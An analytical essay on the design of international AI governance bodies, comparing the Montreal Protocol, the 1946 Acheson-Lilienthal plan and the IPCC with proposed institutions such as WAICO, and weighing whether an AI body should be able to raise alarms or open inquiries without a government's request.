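The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, let industry advise on decisions but not vote on them. Its member governments set up a Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, with committees for refrigeration, fire protection and other uses. Many committee members worked for companies that made or used the chemicals. The committees advised on how quickly each use could switch to a substitute, and governments then chose the deadlines.

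This worked well for halons, gases used in fire extinguishers that are especially harmful to the ozone layer. Fire-protection specialists concluded that users could manage largely by recycling existing stocks. Governments ended production in developed countries at the start of 1994, two years earlier than for the main refrigerant gases. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the treaty, gives the technical committees much of the credit for its progress. Experts from rival firms could challenge one another's claims about what was impossible, which no diplomat could do.

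The Montreal Protocol worked less well where users had no cheap substitute. American strawberry growers were still getting exemptions for methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, about a decade after the 2005 deadline. In 2012, governments adopted rules requiring members of the Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to disclose conflicts of interest. The UN AI Panel could adopt the same requirement immediately.

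Rival AI developers could also check one another's claims about what is technically feasible, and they would have a motive to expose a competitor's weak safety tests. But all the developers on a panel might agree that a proposed delay was unnecessary, because a developer that holds back a model for six months has nothing to sell in its place, whereas a chemical company that gave up an old refrigerant could sell a new one. The ozone treaty dealt with this kind of shared interest by leaving the deadlines to governments.

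### A plan for public ownership, 1946

In March 1946, a group of advisers to the US government, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from General Electric and Monsanto, proposed ending the dependence on other people's knowledge altogether. Their plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, argued that inspection alone would fail to prevent a nuclear arms race because inspectors would know less than the engineers they were watching, and talented scientists would not want to be policemen.

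An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. It would license countries and companies to do less dangerous work, such as operating small research reactors. Because its staff would do the leading research themselves, they would recognize a new danger early. Violations would also be easier to detect, because any mine or enrichment plant outside the Authority's control would break the rules, and nobody would have to prove its owner's intent.

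The plan did not survive the Cold War. Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the UN in June 1946, adding a rule that no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union objected that it would have to open its territory to inspection while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. It also expected most members to side with Washington. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

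An AI authority of this kind would build the most capable systems itself, so it would not have to wait for a company to report a dangerous result. Taking over the technology would be much harder than in 1946, when the US government owned its nuclear plants and had few commercial interests to buy out. The plan also depended on a clear line between dangerous and safe activities, which AI can blur. Anthropic developed Mythos to find software flaws so that defenders could fix them, but attackers could use the same ability to exploit them. An authority that ran its own models would also be judging its own work, and it might be as slow as any company to admit that one of them was unsafe.

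### An oil company and the climate panel's chair

Companies can influence an international body through their home governments even if they have no seats on its councils. In February 2001, a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil raised the possibility of replacing Robert Watson, the IPCC's chair, in a memo to the White House. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained the memo under freedom-of-information law and published it in April 2002, just before governments voted on the post. Rajendra Pachauri of India, whom the United States backed, won with 76 votes to Watson's 49.

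The memo shows that ExxonMobil asked for something the American government later supported, but it doesn't prove that the company decided the result. Many developing countries wanted a chair from the developing world, and most of the 76 governments had no reason to please an American oil company. The public learned of the request only because American law gave outsiders a right to the document. An AI body could require its members to publish what companies send them about the body's staff and agenda, though governments might well refuse such a rule.

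An AI developer would probably find this route easier than ExxonMobil did. The White House accord took five days to go from a dinner conversation to a document signed by the president. Such a company could persuade its own government not to raise a matter in a state-triggered system, or ask that government to replace the official who had raised one in a body-triggered system.

### A voice, a vote and a duty to disclose

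Proposals to "include industry" in an AI body often leave open which of three quite different things they mean.

| | What it involves | Where it exists | What it does to the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voice | The company gives evidence or advice | The Security Council briefing, the Montreal Protocol's panels | Others hear of problems they would have missed, but the company chooses what to tell them |
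| A vote | The company helps to decide on agenda items or texts | Employers in the ILO | The company has a stake in the result, and can help to keep a subject off the list |
| A duty to disclose | The company must hand over specified facts | Reactor licensing, chemical declarations, the EU's AI Act | The body can learn of facts that the company would rather keep quiet |

The argument about private developers concerns knowledge that the international body lacks, and only a duty to disclose addresses that directly. An executive can brief the Security Council candidly about general risks and still leave out last week's failed test. A vote would give companies a say in which subjects come up without obliging them to reveal anything. If companies had to hand over their test results, the body could be well informed without giving them a seat or a vote, although their engineers' advice would still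 help others interpret the results.

An international body can't easily impose such a duty by itself. Governments rejected the UN Sub-Commission's attempt to place human rights duties directly on companies, and the chemical weapons treaty obliges each state to pass its own reporting laws. If the United States and China stay outside an AI treaty, the remaining members could still require disclosure from anyone who sells AI in their markets, as the EU does. A developer might then keep its best model out of those markets. Such laws would also be hard to apply to a model that a company used only in its own offices abroad, even if that model was the most likely to cause an emergency.

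## The arguments for and against giving an AI body its own initiative

If a law made developers disclose their test results, an international AI body could learn from them that something was wrong. The body would still need a right of own initiative to act before a government asked it to. Supporters and opponents of this right each rely on four main premises, and some of these are much stronger than others.

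### The case for own initiative

Supporters start from these claims:

1. AI changes faster than governments arrange to discuss it.
2. The states that host the leading developers gain from keeping some matters off the agenda.
3. Expert staff notice some problems before governments do.
4. Governments keep the final decision anyway.

They conclude that an AI body should be able to raise matters without waiting for a government.

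The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year, so a problem that arises at a random time waits six months on average for the next meeting. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, it nearly triples during that wait. Opponents of giving an AI body its own initiative can reply that determined governments can act without waiting for a yearly meeting. Within a week of Russia's invasion, 39 governments had referred the situation in Ukraine to the International Criminal Court, whereas WHO, which needed no government's request, took 138 days to raise the alarm over Ebola. On this view, most delays come from reluctance to act, which can affect an international body's officials as well as governments.

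But governments acted quickly on Ukraine because everyone could see the invasion. Hardly anyone sees a failed safety test inside a company, so someone has to tell governments that they have a reason to meet. Giving the AI body the right to call a meeting would remove the delay before governments come together, but it wouldn't shorten the time they then take to agree. The speed of AI is therefore a good argument for a fairly small power such as this one.

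The United States recently refused to let the UN Disarmament Commission discuss emerging technologies, which gives some support to the claim about leading states. But the leading states are rivals, so China has strong reasons to publicize an American company's failure, and any of some 190 other governments could do so too. If each of 190 governments has an independent 2% chance of raising a given problem, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁹⁰, or about 98%, which seems to leave little need for an official to do it.

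This calculation assumes that all 190 governments know about the problem. If only three do, the chance falls to about 6%. The calculation also assumes that governments decide independently, which they don't. The United States and China both have developers to protect, and each may keep quiet about the other's for fear of retaliation. Such fear is one likely reason why no government is known to have requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection. Supporters of own initiative therefore have a good case where few governments know the facts. But a secretariat can't raise a problem it hasn't been told about, so the power is of little use without a duty to disclose.

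Expert staff sometimes notice problems first, as IAEA inspectors did with North Korea's plutonium. However, WHO heard of most big outbreaks from the affected governments, and in AI the developer or its testers will usually know before any international official. The staff's main advantage would be comparing results from many developers, which no single company can do.

The more test results the body compares, though, the more false alarms it will raise. Suppose its staff review 200 results a year, two of which reveal a real danger, and their method catches 90% of real dangers but wrongly flags 5% of harmless results. On average they will raise about two true alarms and ten false ones a year, and governments will soon start ignoring the warnings.

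If a second laboratory repeats every alarming test, with the same error rates but independent mistakes, false alarms fall to about one every two years, and roughly three-quarters of the remaining alarms are real. But the two tests together miss 19% of real dangers instead of 10%. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because laboratories that use the same benchmark would make some of the same mistakes.

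The premise that governments keep the final decision is the weakest of the four, and supporters offer it mainly to reassure governments. An inquiry can harm its target before reaching any finding, and the US government saw even the WHO's non-binding alarms as a threat to its sovereignty. Opponents can argue that the body doesn't need the right to start procedures unless using it has some effect, in which case governments have given up some control.

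Supporters should concede that governments would lose the option of staying silent without explaining why. What else they lose depends on the power. If an official can only call a meeting, governments can still write any text they like, or none, but they are much less free if the official has the sole right to propose the text. The case for initiative is therefore much stronger for powers to raise an alarm or call a meeting than for the kind of proposal power the European Commission holds.

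### The case for state control

Opponents rely on a different set of claims:

1. A body that acts without the leading states' consent will find that they ignore it or leave.
2. Unelected officials have no mandate to rank the world's priorities.
3. Experts bring their own emphases.
4. Companies can capture a small staff more easily than they can capture many governments.

They conclude that only governments should decide what the body takes up.

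State consent matters more in AI than in most fields because so few countries have frontier developers. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international rules could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Nearly all of these are American or Chinese, so an international body would have few of them left to govern if both countries left.

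However, giving states control of the body is a poor guarantee that they would stay in it, since the United States has announced that it will leave even the government-run climate panel.

Opponents' consent argument is strong against imposed inspections. Only the US government can compel an American developer to admit inspectors, so a right to inspect can't be enforced there if the US never accepted it. The argument is weak against warnings based on public evidence, such as the UN AI Panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in, because they don't require a government to compel access.

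The objection about mandates matters more because agenda time is limited. In Geneva in July 2026, 163 delegations attended a two-day Dialogue. If each had spoken for three minutes, the speeches would have taken more than eight hours. When an unelected official adds an item, it takes time from items that governments wanted.

Governments' claim to represent people is uneven, since many never face a free election. The UN General Assembly also gives one vote each to Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, and India, with more than 1.4 billion. But most ministers have to answer at home for what they neglect, while the head of a global secretariat doesn't. This is a strong argument against letting an official set the order of the whole agenda, but a much weaker one against letting an official add a single urgent item that a large majority of governments could remove.

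A large panel can still be biased in what it emphasizes. Averaging the views of 40 members reduces their individual quirks by a factor of about six, the square root of 40, but it doesn't reduce a leaning they all share, perhaps because they trained in the same field. Governments have leanings too, and often money at stake, as the dispute over income groups in the climate panel's summary showed.

Opponents can answer that everyone knows whom a delegate represents and can take that into account, while readers may mistake a scientist's leaning for neutral judgement. That is a good reason for the disclosures that the UN AI Panel's critics want, but a weak reason to give the choice to delegates.

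The argument about capture is that few people understand frontier models, so a company can influence a secretariat by lending it engineers, supplying its data, or offering its staff far better salaries. Winning over 190 governments would take much longer, but a company rarely has to do that to keep a subject off the agenda. If the agenda needs consensus, one government can block a subject, and the company's own government is the easiest to reach, as the White House accord suggests.

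A company would still gain more from capturing the secretariat than from capturing a government, because a friendly secretariat can draft favourable texts as well as suppress unfavourable ones. The safest arrangement is therefore probably to let any government, or the secretariat, start a procedure alone. A company that wanted to keep a matter quiet would then have to win over the secretariat and every government that knew the facts.

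### What Washington and the developing countries want

The United States has based its position at the UN on sovereignty. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". American diplomats objected to the UN AI Panel and the Global Dialogue in similar terms, and President Trump repeated the point at the General Assembly a year after Kratsios's speech.

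In these terms, the United States objects to the UN having any authority over AI, so its objection would remain even if governments alone controlled the agenda. At the Disarmament Commission, Washington refused an item that other governments wanted to discuss and that no independent official had put forward. Washington is more willing to talk when it helps choose the subjects. The Business Times' *Waico* describes the AI dialogue that the United States and China announced on 26 September as a practical effort to put guardrails on their technological rivalry.

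In the 2025 negotiations over the Panel, developing countries asked for the loose link to governments that Oweke described, rather than a power to approve the Panel's text. They also didn't think the UN was doing too much, since their bloc later wanted the Panel to go beyond its mandate and make recommendations.

The demand makes sense for a government with no frontier developer and few specialists. The Panel is one of its few sources of advice, and it would like that advice to address its own problems. A panel that takes no guidance from any government may in practice take much of its outlook from universities and laboratories in rich countries. António Guterres raised a related worry in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*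 (2026).

The rich countries' resistance to such a link is also reasonable, because guidance about administration can easily become guidance about conclusions.

The American and developing-country positions are both arguments against a fully independent body, but they would lead to opposite results. Washington wants the UN to do less about AI, while most developing countries want it to do more and want their governments to help choose what it does. The two sides could probably agree to restrict the Panel's freedom, but they would agree on very little else.

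### What the proposed bodies could start unasked

Most proposals for an AI institution concentrate on its functions, such as setting standards or monitoring compliance. A function reveals surprisingly little about who could start it. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sorted the possible functions into four model bodies:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, which would build scientific agreement on risks and opportunities
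- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership to give poorer countries access to advanced AI
- an AI Safety Project, which would bring researchers together with computing power and advanced models

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" compares its proposed Governance Organization to the IAEA and FATF, among others. The IAEA's staff can ask for an inspection themselves, whereas FATF's member governments control its reviews. Two states could therefore both support a Governance Organization and have completely different procedures in mind. The same is true of the proposed Commission, which could copy the rules of either the IPCC or the UN AI Panel.

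The same year, Robert Trager, one of the co-authors, and another group of colleagues made a more specific proposal in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international organization would certify jurisdictions, rather than companies or AI projects, by checking whether their regulation meets international standards. Other states could then refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country specialized chips.

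Certification largely avoids the need for an accusation, because a state that wants to keep trading has a reason to submit to a review without a rival government or an official singling it out. Accusations are harder to avoid if a certified country's regulator later stops doing its job. Someone must then call for a new review, and if only governments can do so, their reluctance to accuse each other becomes a problem again.

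Belfield combines certification with an "IAEA for AI", called the International AI Agency. Like the IAEA, it would spread the benefits of the technology and check safeguards. It would grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes in five phases, from joint testing of models to trial audits and inspections of data centres. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Importing countries would have a strong incentive to accept routine checks, but the United States would face much less pressure because the scheme builds on American export controls.

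At the national level, Belfield proposed that the amount of computing used to train a model should trigger scrutiny. Several governments had adopted or drafted rules that applied extra checks above a threshold, commonly 10²⁶ operations for training one model. A planned training run above the threshold would start a review, regardless of what officials thought of the company. Belfield acknowledged that significant improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for this approach. Algorithms have since improved so quickly that such a threshold could miss some very capable models.

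The paper also describes a way to look for undeclared training runs. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing about what it is computing. If a company secretly diverts 1% of its chips, the chance of checking at least one of them in *n* random checks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 300 checks. An international body could run such checks daily without first deciding that a company looks suspicious, though it would miss any chips the company had never registered.

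China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only one of these institutions that governments have begun to set up. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, followed at the end of that month (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

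*外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that WAICO had 38 founding members by November and that China had become the first to ratify. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that the Russian government has also accepted the agreement. The Business Times pointed out that none of the original 29 members belongs to the G7 or the EU. China's ambassador in Washington has publicly invited the United States to join (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*).

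The founding agreement calls WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization". "Independent" seems to mean legally separate from other organizations, because WAICO's members are governments. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications association of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. In *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, 孙 and 周 (2026) write that WAICO's first priority will be helping developing countries build AI expertise, and that membership will not bring "unnecessary" restrictions on a country's AI development.

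Neither account includes a power to raise an alarm or investigate a developer. Even if WAICO's staff can start work without being asked, the announced functions suggest that this work would be a training course or a draft standard. 孙 and 周 report that the agreement covers the organization's structure and decision procedure, and its members have committed themselves to sovereign equality and consultation. Those principles suggest that governments would decide jointly, but they are compatible with either consensus or majority voting.

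Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, would instead put the UN at the centre. They led the study for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organization, and call for global governance that is inclusive, "authoritative and efficient". "Authoritative" could describe a system whose officials can act on their own or one in which governments approve every step.

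The table compares the proposals as their summaries and official announcements outline them, with "open" marking a point that an outline doesn't settle.

| Proposed body | What would start its work | Who would control it | Role of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | A standing task of assessing risks and opportunities; open who picks the subjects | Governments | Open |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Standard-setting and perhaps monitoring; open whether it could investigate unasked | Governments, possibly with other groups | Industry groups might share the monitoring |
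| Frontier AI Collaborative | Programmes to widen access to AI | A public-private partnership | Partners |
| AI Safety Project | Research; open who picks the subjects | Open | They might run parallel research, and the project would need access to their models |
| Trager's certification body | Reviews of countries' regulation; open who could reopen a case | States | They answer to national regulators |
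| International AI Agency | Monitoring of safeguards, later trial audits and inspections | Open; it would grow out of government institutes and summits | They answer to national regulators |
| WAICO | Training, standards and joint projects; no alarm or inquiry announced | Member governments | Open |
| UN-centred framework | Open | The UN | Open, though several companies' staff contributed to the study |

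None of the outlines specifies a voting rule or who would appoint the body's head. Judging by the record of older bodies, those rules could matter more than the body's functions.

People from AI companies helped to write several of these plans. Ho and colleagues' paper has eleven authors, four of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and the contributors to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's study include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. This suggests that a new secretariat would have trouble finding experts without such ties, though it doesn't show that the companies shaped the conclusions.

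### Mixed designs and what they need

The arguments for and against initiative conflict less if those who can start a procedure are not those who decide its outcome. In the simplest design, the head of the secretariat can raise an alarm, but governments make every decision. Once a second laboratory had confirmed a dangerous result, the head could convene the council within, say, seven days and give every member the evidence. Governments would then write their own text and vote on it. The Call for Control's clause about convening states could accommodate this.

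The power to put an item on the agenda would work only if the developer's home government couldn't strike the item by itself, so the item would have to stay unless a large majority voted to remove it. The head of the body would also need some protection against being denied a second term or being removed from the post, as José Bustani was. A single long term, with removal only for grave misconduct after a hearing, would provide most of that protection.

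Governments that distrust officials may prefer a seconding rule, under which the experts could flag a model to all members but the council would discuss it only if at least one government asked. This would keep much of the benefit of own initiative, because the flag would tell every government what only a few had known. In the earlier example, the flag alone would raise the chance of someone acting from 6% to 98%.

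The actual gain would be smaller because many governments depend on the same American or Chinese companies for their AI and would hesitate together. Seconding therefore needs at least a few members that can risk annoying both the United States and China, and a rule that the flag goes to all members at once. If the flag went first to the home government for comment, with no deadline, that government could delay it indefinitely.

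Governments have more at stake in inquiries, so they will want more control over them. One compromise is to let the body open an inquiry unless a large majority objects within a few days, similar to the rule for chemical weapons challenge inspections. Suppose that in a council of 40 states, 12 want an inquiry, 8 oppose it and 20 prefer not to say. The inquiry would fail if it needed 21 votes in favour, but if 27 votes were needed to stop it, it would go ahead without any of the 20 having to accuse a powerful country in public.

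This design needs the leading states' agreement in advance, because an inquiry into an American or Chinese developer could otherwise use only published evidence. The United States and China might agree more readily to routine visits and random chip checks that apply equally to both. Each would learn something about the other's developers in return for opening its own to inspection. The council would also have to exclude the developer's home state from the vote.

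For scientific work, the conflict between the Panel's independence and the developing countries' demand looks fairly easy to reduce. Governments could be entitled to put questions to the Panel, which would have to answer each one or publish its reasons for declining, as the European Commission must with requests for legislative proposals. The Panel would keep a fixed share of its time, perhaps a third, for subjects nobody had requested. The Oxford proposal divided the choice of subjects in a similar way.

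Such a right to ask questions would need funding that no single donor controls, because a Panel that had to find a sponsor for each answer would mostly answer governments and foundations that could pay. It would also need a limit on the number of questions, since two from each of 193 governments would keep 40 part-time scientists busy for years. The General Assembly could adopt the right and both conditions when it reviews the Panel's mandate in its 2027 session.
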